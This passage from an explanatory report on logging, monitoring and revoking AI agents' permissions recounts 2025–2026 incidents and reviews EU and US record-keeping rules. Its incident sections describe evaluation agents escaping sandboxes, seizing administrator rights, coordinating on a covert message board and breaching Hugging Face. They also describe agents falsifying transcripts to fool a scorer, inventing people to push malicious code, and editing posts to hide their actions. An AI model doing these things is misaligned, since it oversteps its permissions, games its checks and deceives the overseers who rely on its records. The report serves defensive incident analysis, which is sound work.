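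A second check can also reduce false alerts. If it keeps 90% of the real alerts and 1% of the false ones, about nine real and ten false alerts remain of the original thousand or so. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. When Leong combined the memory-poisoning detector with the check on recipients, the pair still flagged 58 of the 129 legitimate emails, because the recipient check flagged all of them and so removed none of the detector's false alerts.

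### From a log entry to a revoked permission

An alert does not have to stop the agent. The firm can choose among six responses, each more disruptive than the one before:

| Response | For the example agent | Cost if the alert is false |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Save the alert with the call that caused it | A little storage |
| Alert | Notify the agent's owner | A few minutes of the owner's time |
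| Ask for approval | Hold the email until the employee decides | A delay to one email |
| Narrow | Allow only the signed contract from now on | Other documents have to wait |
| Suspend | Pause all the agent's work | Every task stops until someone resumes it |
| Revoke | Withdraw the grant | Someone has to issue a new grant |

Software can make the milder decisions separately for each call. *Agentao* (2026) describes a harness that allows a call, asks for approval or denies it. Some prohibitions take precedence over all other rules, and a broad permission cannot override a restriction on one task. The firm could therefore always prohibit emails to unknown addresses and ask the employee only about unusual documents.

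Refusing a single call is often enough, particularly if the agent is told why. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) checked each proposed call against a formal policy before it ran. If the call broke a rule, the agent received the rule and a hint. In tests of five models on simulated customer-service work, agents without the check executed at least 33 forbidden calls, while agents with it executed none and completed about as many tasks. Four of the five models completed more tasks when refusals included the explanation.

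Suspension and revocation are for cases where the agent's next call may be harmful in a way that no rule covers. Ending the agent's session is a separate step, and Help Net Security reports that it takes some organisations longer than revoking credentials.

### When should software suspend an agent by itself?

Automatic suspension saves the minutes or hours before a person reads the alert, but it also stops legitimate work. Let $p$ be the probability that an alert is real, $H$ the harm that a suspension would prevent and $C$ the cost of stopping an agent that did nothing wrong. On average, suspension is worthwhile if

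$$pH > (1-p)C$$

In the example with a million calls, $p$ is about 1%, so the harm would have to be roughly 100 times as bad as the interruption to justify interrupting the agent. Losing a client's complete folder might well be that much worse than a ten-minute pause, but an unusual number of file reads probably isn't. If half the alerts are real, the harm only has to be worse than the interruption.

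False alarms also accumulate over a run. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) evaluated a monitor that reads a model's internal states to detect calls that leak information. Of the calls it flagged, 24% were real leaks. Its threshold allowed a false-alarm rate of 5% per call, but 59% of episodes contained at least one flag and would be interrupted if a firm suspended the agent at the first flag. The paper recommends setting the threshold per episode if a flag will stop the episode.

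Suspension also comes late when the change in behaviour is small. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) simulated a system that switched to a safer but more expensive alternative when its monitor raised an alarm. When the failure rate rose from 2% to 20%, the monitor always raised an alarm, after an average of 55 more tasks, and total failures fell from about 220 to 41. When the rate rose only to 8%, it did so in 45% of simulations, after an average of 490 tasks. Fewer failures did not always mean a lower total cost, because the firm also had to pay for the alternative.

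Mistaken responses do less harm when they can be reversed. *Optional Traps* blocked a client for 15 minutes after it used a decoy, and the other agents kept their access. The legitimate agent that used a decoy could have resumed its work afterwards. Short blocks also limit how much an attacker could disrupt the firm's work by planting text that makes an honest agent trigger the alarm, which is a risk with any automatic suspension.

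For the example agent, the gateway can refuse an email to an unlisted address without suspending anything, since the grant already forbids it. An unusual document for the lawyer can wait for the employee's approval. If the agent uses a decoy credential, or calls arrive under its token after its heartbeats stop, the gateway can suspend it immediately and notify its owner. Alerts from a learned baseline or a model that reads the log should go to a person first, because the tests so far don't justify letting either one stop the agent by itself.

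## How did logging and revocation perform in recent incidents?

Revoking a permission usually takes seconds or minutes in tests, but in most of the incidents below, days or weeks passed before the access ended or the affected party heard about it. The table gives the main dates for four incidents. A fifth, from a Microsoft report, took only minutes and is described separately.

| Incident | Improper access | First noticed | Access ended | Affected party told |
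|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen tokens of the Drift chat agent | 8 to at least 18 August 2025 | By 20 August | 20 August, for the main set of tokens | By late August |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | OpenAI knew in August | Not clear | 10 September |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July 2026 | By 13 July, by Hugging Face itself | 13 July | 20 July, when OpenAI identified its agents |
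| UK AI Security Institute's test | 25 to 28 July 2026 | 28 July | 28 July, within an hour of the alert | By 4 August, in GitHub's case |

### Tokens stolen from a chat agent

Drift, a chat agent for company websites made by the software firm Salesloft, held OAuth tokens for its customers' accounts at Salesforce, where companies keep records about their own clients. In August 2025 an attacker used stolen copies of these tokens to extract data. Google's threat researchers dated the misuse from 8 August to at least 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce on 20 August, twelve days after the misuse began.

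The tokens were valid and belonged to an application that the customers had approved, so an enforcement point that checked only the token would have accepted them. The attacker deleted the query jobs that had extracted the data, but Google's researchers found that this did not affect Salesforce's logs, so customers could still work out what the attacker had taken. The logs survived because the attacker's permission to query data did not include permission to change them.

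Revoking the Salesforce tokens left two problems. The attacker had searched the stolen records for passwords and cloud keys, so each customer had to find and replace the ones in its own records. Drift also held tokens for other services. On 28 August, Google reported that the attacker had used tokens from Drift's email integration to read messages in a small number of Google Workspace accounts on 9 August. Google revoked those tokens too. If Salesloft had started from a complete list of Drift's grants, it could have withdrawn both sets of tokens on 20 August.

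A firm may have little time to act once a credential leaks. In the case described in Microsoft's ARTEX report of November 2026, about five minutes passed between the search and access to the data. The Google API keys that Leon deleted in his tests kept working for a median of about 16 minutes, so even a firm that noticed such a leak and deleted the key immediately could have been too late. One case doesn't show how common this speed is, but it is a reason to use limits that apply before anyone notices a leak, such as a narrow scope or a rule that the token works only from the firm's own network.

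### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and the agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access. The agents escaped the sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives the fullest account.

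The agents began with access to an internal package service, which OpenAI had given them so that they could install software. Many of them shared one credential for it. Agents discovered that they could also use the service to leave messages for each other. They didn't need a security flaw to do this, because the credential allowed them to write to the service and nobody had restricted what they wrote.

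OpenAI had several chances to notice:

- **Around 26 May:** an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **26 June:** agents exploited a flaw in the package service to gain administrator rights, then created administrator accounts of their own.
- **27 June:** a monitoring tool reported that something was scanning the internal network. Responders traced this to the evaluation and found the message board, but the staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop.
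- **4 and 5 July:** the package service failed under the agents' heavy use. Responders investigated, discovered the administrator access, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials.
- **6 and 7 July:** OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed the shared credential from new runs, and resumed the evaluations.
- **8 July:** agents reached the internet again, about 47 hours after the rebuilt service had come online.

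Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The revocation on 5 July came eight days after the alert on 27 June because someone looked at the evidence and decided to let the run continue, not because the token was slow to cancel. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the message board was.

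OpenAI's revocation of the old credential on 5 July also had a limited effect, because the agents did not depend on that credential and OpenAI had not closed the route to the internet. The rebuilt service still accepted requests from the agents, and they found another flaw in it. On 9 July the service issued them anonymous access tokens that were valid for a year, although their later attempts to turn these into administrator rights failed.

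### How the two companies found the connection

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The next day, agents obtained credentials from Hugging Face's own production systems. These credentials appeared on the board 26 minutes after the first leak of internal data. Any agent that read the board could pick them up, so stopping the agent that found them would not have ended the attack.

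Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company noticed the intrusion through a system that uses language models to sort security alerts. The company cut the attackers' network access on 13 July. The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC, about 58 hours after the first leak, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Much of the intrusion happened over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

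When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it could reconstruct what the attacker had done from a log of more than 17,000 events, but it did not know who was responsible or which model the agents used. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July at 12:03 UTC, a monitoring tool at OpenAI reported unusual calls involving accounts linked to the package service. Responders began to stop the evaluation at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud systems. They had regained administrator access with a signing key that earlier agents had stolen and left in the service's storage. Anyone with such a key can create new administrator tokens, so revoking the existing tokens does not shut out the holder until the firm replaces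 the key.

On 20 July, OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same. It had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and had asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says the realisation came when Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. Hugging Face had also recorded the address of OpenAI's package service and the account where the agents kept their files. Each company had held part of the evidence for a week, but no one identified the attacker until the two sets of records were compared.

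The public learned of OpenAI's role on 21 July, five days after the original disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI reported on 23 July that all workloads using that family of research models had stopped, but on 29 July it found and stopped one more version.

### What the logs allowed investigators to reconstruct

Hugging Face's records were good enough to show how much customer data the attackers had reached. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's finding that the attackers accessed five customer datasets and that the only customer records they read were operational data about searches. Without records of what the attackers read, the company could only have listed everything they might have seen.

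OpenAI's records came under closer examination. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. Their report is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They worked from two main sources:

1. **The message board.** A copy of the relevant storage contained about 1.2 million entries, which they pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files.
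2. **The transcripts.** About 1,300 transcripts recorded the agents' reasoning and actions, each covering one agent's run.

The researchers traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They could also follow a task from the agent that assigned it to the agents that carried it out. Ordinary logs often omit this kind of delegation chain.

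They used the board to test whether the transcripts were complete, searching them for the actions that had written 100 randomly chosen messages. The agents in the dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but the recorded actions covered only a little over 90% of it because most transcripts had small gaps, partly from container resets. Dai and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison with a second record. Without the board, nobody could have estimated how much was missing.

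The board was not fully independent of the agents, though, because they had gained administrator rights that might have let them edit or delete messages before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. The researchers found attempts to do this but no successes, and think the agents are unlikely to have changed much of what was copied.

Each transcript had an approximate start and end time but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the researchers that it could not reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available. The researchers estimated them instead, and checked their method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI retrieved exact times. Recording a time with each tool call would have required almost no extra resources and made the order of events in a fast attack much easier to establish.

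**False entries.** Some agents made a transcript show one command while a different one ran, to convince an automated scorer that they had solved their tasks properly. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases they saw were small, obvious tests, and the agents' preparations remained visible. But the true share is probably higher, because the program that searched for false entries missed some known cases. A more careful falsification might also leave no trace in a transcript.

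OpenAI writes that it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool calls, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with 96 falsified transcripts unless the company means a different set of logs. The disagreement matters because a monitor that reads a false entry can't raise an alert about the command that really ran.

Many transcripts contained millions of *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model processes. This was too much for the researchers to read, so they relied on agents using GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, at an estimated cost of $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. One agent missed a large part of the data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident, and the researchers could not rule out that it misled them deliberately.

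Hugging Face used language models to analyze its logs and says it finished in hours what would normally take days. The first models it tried, through commercial services, refused because the attacker's commands looked like a request to carry out an attack, so the company switched to a model it could run on its own computers. A firm that plans to analyze its logs this way should test its model on realistic logs before an incident.

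The records are strong evidence of what the agents did but weaker evidence of why they did it. The two investigations describe the motive differently, even though the transcripts include the agents' reasoning. OpenAI concludes that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, since many already believed their tasks were impossible.

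### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had an incident later the same month. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents did not have to escape to reach the internet this time, because the institute had given them open access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and nobody had told the agents what they were not allowed to do online.

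AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

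On the morning of 28 July, security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. According to Out-Law, the institute disabled access to the models for all users and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre later that day.

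That response was quick, but the hour is counted from the alert. The agents' improper activity had started on 25 July, so up to three days passed before anyone at AISI noticed. The monitoring covered the institute's systems in general and was not designed to watch the evaluation. Tor use triggered the alert, so an agent doing the same things over an ordinary connection might have continued for longer.

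AISI then reviewed all 122 runs using software and human experts. The records contained more than 212,000 messages, according to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*. They were more reliable than the agent's public posts, because the agent had edited its earlier posts to look harmless after someone challenged it.

Stopping the runs did not remove everything that the agents had created. One had left public instructions for using its accounts and files, and later agents had found and used them. AISI had to work with GitHub, which hosted this material, to take it down. AISI notified GitHub before publishing its report, which Cyber Daily dates to 4 August, so GitHub heard within a week of the alert. AISI also contacted other affected parties but does not say when.

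### Eighty-four days at the Medicare portal

The longest delay involved a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The improper access was on 18 June 2026, between OpenAI's first warnings in May and the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI knew about it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

These 84 days include both detection and notification. If OpenAI learned of the access on 1 August, detection took 44 days and notification another 40. If it learned on 31 August, detection took 74 days and notification 10. Detection therefore took longer than notification, whichever day in August OpenAI learned of the access. Even 10 days is longer than AISI took to inform GitHub, which was at most a week.

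The government could not use OpenAI's records to investigate until it knew they existed. Meanwhile, its own portal logs may have been near the end of their retention period. Anyone who discovers improper access to another organisation's system can reduce the risk of losing logs by immediately asking that organisation to preserve them, before the full investigation is complete.

### Which delay was longest?

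The next table separates the delays as far as the published dates allow. *Attribution* means finding out who was responsible.

| Incident | Longest delay | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Detecting the misuse and revoking the main set of tokens | 12 days |
| Medicare portal | Detecting the access | 44 to 74 days |
| OpenAI's package service | Deciding to act on an alert | 8 days |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Attributing it to OpenAI's agents | 7 days after Hugging Face ended the access |
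| AISI's test | Detecting the activity or notifying GitHub | Up to 3 days and up to 7 days |

None of the longest delays in these cases can be traced to the technical step of making an enforcement point refuse a credential. AISI ended its runs within an hour of the alert. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials the same day it found the administrator access. A firm that cuts its revocation lag from five minutes to five seconds gains little if it takes a week to notice the problem. The five-minute case in Microsoft's ARTEX report is a reason to shorten both the revocation lag and the time it takes to notice a problem.

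These figures don't show how long a typical delay is, because published incidents are not a representative sample. Organisations with poor logs are less likely to notice an incident, and some organisations that notice one never publish it. Two of the five cases come from cyber tests with safeguards switched off, and three involve OpenAI. An office agent that emails documents would probably do less damage in an hour, but the firm using it might have no security staff to read the alerts.

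### Which records would have helped?

There was no single list of all the tokens the Drift agent held, with the service and scope of each. Such a list would have shown on 20 August that the email tokens needed attention too, though it would not have revealed the theft. To detect the theft sooner, someone would have had to compare each token's use with its normal pattern, such as the addresses Drift usually connected from.

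With a live record of the outside services each run contacted, AISI could have noticed the problem before the agent turned to Tor. An agent that needs internet access only to download tools for a test has no reason to create accounts or message strangers. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can flag or block such actions during a run, and stricter limits on which sites agents can reach.

A similar record of outside connections might have shortened the detection delay in the Medicare case, if someone had checked it every day. A log can't do much about the second delay, because once OpenAI knew, someone with the duty and authority to tell the Australian government had to do so.

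The attack on Hugging Face might have been attributed sooner if the companies had exchanged fingerprints of the stolen credentials. If Hugging Face had sent these to other AI companies on 13 July, OpenAI could have searched its agents' transcripts and the message board for a match without either company revealing a working credential. Nobody has tested this on an incident of that size, but a match between credentials did eventually connect the two investigations. That match happened only because OpenAI asked for a revocation that Hugging Face had already carried out.

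If each agent had used its own credential instead of a shared one, the responders on 27 June could have cut off the agents on the message board and left the others running. That might have made the decision easier.

OpenAI claims that its present monitoring, which covers the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The company made this estimate after it knew what to look for. OpenAI now also expects the teams that receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule is more relevant to the failure on 27 June, when a genuine alert did not stop the run. If that alert had counted as severe, the run should have stopped that day under the new rule.

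## What records do laws and standards require?

The EU AI Act's binding rules on logs cover only *high-risk* AI systems. The example agent, which summarises a client's folder and emails documents to a lawyer, is not one, so the rules would not require the consulting firm to log the agent's actions. Most documents that deal with agents in more detail are drafts or advice, which nobody has to follow.

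### When an agent counts as high-risk

The Act classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose, not by how independently it acts. A system can be high-risk in two ways:

- **Annex III uses.** This annex lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.
- **Annex I products.** This annex lists EU product laws, for example on lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside body to assess it.

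Annex III also covers the administration of justice, but only for systems used by or for judicial authorities, or in similar ways to settle disputes. Emailing a contract to a private lawyer does not fall under this entry.

Now suppose the firm puts job applications in the folder and asks the agent to rank the applicants. The agent becomes high-risk, although its tools and permissions haven't changed. A system with an Annex III use is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, as one that ranks applicants normally does. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider that relies on the exemption must still document its reasons before the system goes on the market, and national authorities should be able to request them.

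The new use also changes the firm's legal role. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority. If the firm bought a general office agent and turned it into a recruitment tool, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original supplier must give the firm documentation, information about known failure modes and technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. If it did, the firm could be responsible for the logging of a harness that it did not write and cannot inspect.

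For products, the 2026 regulation narrowed the definition of a safety component. Software used only for convenience or automation does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The regulation also stopped most of the Act from applying directly to machinery, so an agent that directs a robot arm will instead fall under the EU's machinery law. The Commission must add matching requirements to that law in time for August 2028, including requirements to keep logs and report incidents.

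### Dates and older systems

The logging duties were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III uses and August 2027 for Annex I products. The 2026 regulation moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Union says the main reasons were delays in producing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

A system already on the market when the duties start is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. A system counts as already on the market if the first unit of its type and model went on the market before the duties started. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

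This exception is hard to apply to agents. A supplier could release a recruitment agent in November 2027, then replace its model, add tools and rewrite its instructions over the following year. At some point these changes amount to a significant change of design, but the regulation does not specify whether adding a tool is enough. A supplier can avoid the question by building in the logging from the start.

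### Testing Article 12 on the example agent

Article 12 requires that a high-risk system "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The full text, as given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, also says what the log is for. It must record events relevant to three purposes:

1. identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it;
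2. helping the provider monitor the system after its release;
3. helping the deployer monitor its operation.

A *substantial modification* is a change that the provider did not plan in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Giving the recruitment agent an email tool that the provider never assessed could qualify, and the log would then have to help identify the change. This duty is the closest Article 12 comes to requiring a record of changed permissions. Narrowing the agent's access from all documents to one contract would rarely qualify, even though an auditor needs to know when it happened.

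Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. These logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Article 12 has no such list for an agent that ranks applicants or sends email.

The table applies the Act to the recruitment version of the agent.

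| Question | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which fields? | Events relevant to the three purposes | Whether the log names the recipient, the attachment and the grant |
| Who writes the log? | The system must allow automatic recording | Whether anyone outside the harness keeps a second record |
| Is the log complete? | Recording over the system's lifetime | How anyone would detect a missing email |
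| Can someone alter it? | Nothing specific in Article 12 | Hash chains, signatures and outside checkpoints |
| When did a withdrawal take effect? | Nothing specific in Article 12 | The time of the decision, and when each enforcement point began to refuse |

One could reasonably argue that the first purpose requires the recipient's address, because without it nobody can identify the risk that an applicant's file has gone to a stranger. But a provider could also argue that a list of tool calls is enough. Zhao makes the same criticism from an auditor's perspective, that Article 12 requires recording without specifying which records or writers would settle a particular claim.

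### Keeping the logs and suspending the system

*Article 19* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) also requires providers to keep the system's automatic logs, and *Article 26* (European Commission) requires the same of deployers. Both groups must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them with the records that financial services law already requires.

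Six months would have covered the 84-day delay in the Medicare case, but it might be too short for a rejected applicant who complains after eight months. Six months is only the minimum, and the firm is supposed to choose a period that suits the purpose.

Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. If an outside mail service keeps the only record of a delivery, the company has no duty under these articles to preserve it. The articles also refer to logs that the AI system generates. It is debatable whether that includes the log of a separate gateway or authorization server, which may be the best evidence against a faulty harness. The company can close both gaps by contract, for example by requiring the mail service to keep delivery records for as long as the company keeps its own.

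Article 14 of the Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk, even when used as instructed, must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. Neither article limits how long revocation may take or requires a list of tokens, sub-agents and queued emails that might outlast the suspension.

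### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a *serious incident* to the authorities of the country where it occurred. The Act defines this as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
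- a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused it, or probably did, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. Blue Note Logic's *Reporting of serious incidents* gives a two-day limit for some incidents, and the Act allows ten days after a death. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Where other EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties, Article 73 requires the provider of an Annex III system to report only breaches of fundamental rights, according to activemind.legal.

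A good log helps with these reports because the provider has to judge what caused the incident. But the 15 days start only when the provider becomes aware of the incident. A comparable rule in the Medicare case could have shortened the delay after OpenAI's discovery, but not the longer delay before it.

The 2026 regulation did not postpone Article 73, so the article formally applies from August 2026. However, the rules that define high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and until then it is hard to see which systems the duty could cover. *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (European Commission, 2025) opened a consultation on how to report. The draft guidance itself (European Commission, 2025) leaves out a separate duty under Article 55, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious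 incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's own AI regulator.

The AI Office will also receive incident reports about many high-risk agents whose developer also made the underlying model. For systems it supervises, it can order a company to retain all the data and documents it considers necessary to assess compliance. Such an order could preserve a log that is about to expire, but only once the AI Office knows there is something to investigate.

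The example agent may fall under other reporting rules whether or not it is high-risk. If it emails a folder of personal data to a stranger, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires the firm to document the breach. The firm must also notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The firm would need to know which documents the agent sent and who received them.

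### Standards, drafts and advice

A *technical standard* can supply the details that a law omits, but following it is usually voluntary. Under EU law, if the Official Journal lists a European standard as a *harmonised standard*, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may use another method, but then has to show that its method meets those requirements.

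The table summarizes the main documents. The dates for the two logging standards and the IETF draft come from Zhao, who checked them in September 2026.

| Document | Kind | Status | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Binding law | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Logs of high-risk systems |
| prEN 18229-1 | Draft European standard | Under approval, September 2026 | Logging, as part of a framework for trustworthy AI |
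| ISO/IEC 24970 | International standard, not yet published | Final draft, at its current stage since 28 August 2026 | Logging of AI systems |
| AI Identity Management System (AIMS) | Draft internet standard | First working-group version, September 2026 | Identity and authorization of agents |
| NIST AI 300-1 | Draft guidance | First public draft, July 2026 | Documentation of datasets and models |
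| NIST AI 200-2 | Draft guidance | First public draft, August 2026 | Evaluation of AI systems |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Advice | Published December 2025 | Security risks of agents |
| Joint guidance from US and allied cyber agencies | Advice | Published May 2026 | Agentic AI |

The two logging standards are the most likely to settle which fields a high-risk system should record. Neither was openly available when Zhao tried to read them, so a firm designing its logs now cannot be sure they will meet the standards. A draft European standard also gives no presumption of compliance until it is approved and listed in the Official Journal.

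The IETF draft by Kasselman and colleagues, now called AIMS, sets minimum fields for audit events and says that audit records "MUST" be tamper-evident. In an internet draft, that word sets a condition for software that claims to follow the draft and creates no legal duty. AIMS also leaves each organisation to choose its own policies and compliance criteria, so two firms could both follow it and log different information. OWASP's advice is stricter on one point, because it asks firms to log arguments such as the recipient, which AIMS leaves out of its minimum fields.

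NIST has also begun work on agents' identity and authorization. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how organisations could apply existing identity standards to software agents, and asked for comments. A concept paper comes before a draft standard and imposes no requirements. The two NIST drafts in the table do not fill the gap. Zhao points out that AI 300-1 leaves complete systems to future work, so its templates have no defined field for an approval step or for the rules that decide whether a tool call takes effect.

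OWASP's recommendations are advice, but a client can write them into a contract, and a firm that signs it then has to follow them.

### Do US audit duties reach tool logs?

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028. The consulting firm only runs an agent, so this requirement would not apply to it. The most important records about its agent are in the firm's own harness, gateway and mail service, and even a thorough audit of the developer could miss all of them.

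The audits could come closer to examining tool-access logs when a developer runs agents itself, as OpenAI did in the evaluations that led to the attack on Hugging Face. An auditor might reasonably ask for the agents' transcripts and the alerts about them. But a duty to have an annual audit does not itself require a developer to record each tool call. If transcripts lack the time of each action, as OpenAI's did, an auditor can only report the omission.

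### What a precise duty looks like

Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is an older rule for securities brokers and dealers, and it is much more specific than Article 12. It names the records to keep and how long to keep each kind. A broker must keep copies of the communications it sends about its business for three years, the first two of them in an easily accessible place. For electronic records, it can choose between two kinds of protection:

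- **An unalterable copy.** The system stores the record in a format that nobody can rewrite or erase during the retention period.
- **An audit trail.** The system may allow changes, but it keeps a time-stamped history of every change and deletion, including who made it if that applies, and can recreate the original.

The system must also automatically verify that its processes for storing records are complete and accurate.

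If the consulting firm were a broker and its agent emailed a client about a trade, an inspector would know to ask for the email and either an unalterable copy or its complete history. The inspector could find out within a day whether the broker had kept the email. Under Article 12, the inspector would first have to argue about whether the email's contents were relevant to one of the three purposes.

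The rule was written for business records, not for agents, so it does not require a log of every file an agent read or every permission grant it relied on. Checking the storage process also does not reveal an email that never reached the archive.

A detailed rule can also become outdated. From 1997, the SEC required brokers to keep electronic records in the unalterable format. It didn't add the audit trail as an alternative until 2022, even though other ways of detecting changes had become available in the meantime.

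### How detailed should a mandate be?

The main argument for detailed mandates is that a vague duty lets each company decide what can be proved from its log. A company that doesn't record recipients saves some work, but the omission harms people whose documents were sent to the wrong place. Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to contest what an agent did with their authority, and found few documented deployments in which each action can reliably be traced, limited and contested. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a consensus report by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. They conclude that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability.

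The computing needed for a log entry costs too little to be a serious objection. Companies spend more on the staff who connect several systems, answer auditors and prove compliance. These expenses are a greater burden for small companies. The 2026 regulation gives small companies simpler forms for technical documentation and quality management, but these forms do not change Article 12 or the six-month minimum.

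The privacy objection is stronger against a rule that requires firms to keep the full text of every email and file than against one that requires only a few necessary fields, since a firm can encrypt the sensitive fields or delete them early.

**Early lock-in** is the strongest objection, because the technology still changes every few months. A 2025 law that required each log entry to include MCP's session identifier would have been out of date by July 2026, when the protocol dropped sessions. Bengio and colleagues describe the governance of agents as only beginning to emerge, with much better evidence for some practices than for others. In one related area, the EU has moved towards flexibility by removing the Commission's power to impose a binding template for monitoring systems after release and asking for a voluntary one by September 2027.

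Waiting for standards can also delay a legal duty. The EU wrote a general duty in 2024 and left the details to standards bodies. When the standards were late, it postponed the duty by 16 months for Annex III uses. If the law itself had included a short list of facts that must be recorded, the duty would have depended less on the standards bodies' timetable.

The objection about lock-in applies mainly to formats and protocols. An investigator will want to know who received a document, whichever protocol carried it. For actions with serious effects outside the firm, a law could therefore require a record of the recipient, the item sent, the grant, the approver and the time, along with when permissions changed. It could also require a second writer, as Zhao proposes for standards. The law would leave hashing methods, file formats and identifiers to standards, which are easier to revise. Limiting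 the rule to actions with serious outside effects would spare the firm from logging every harmless file read, though regulators would still have to decide which effects are serious.
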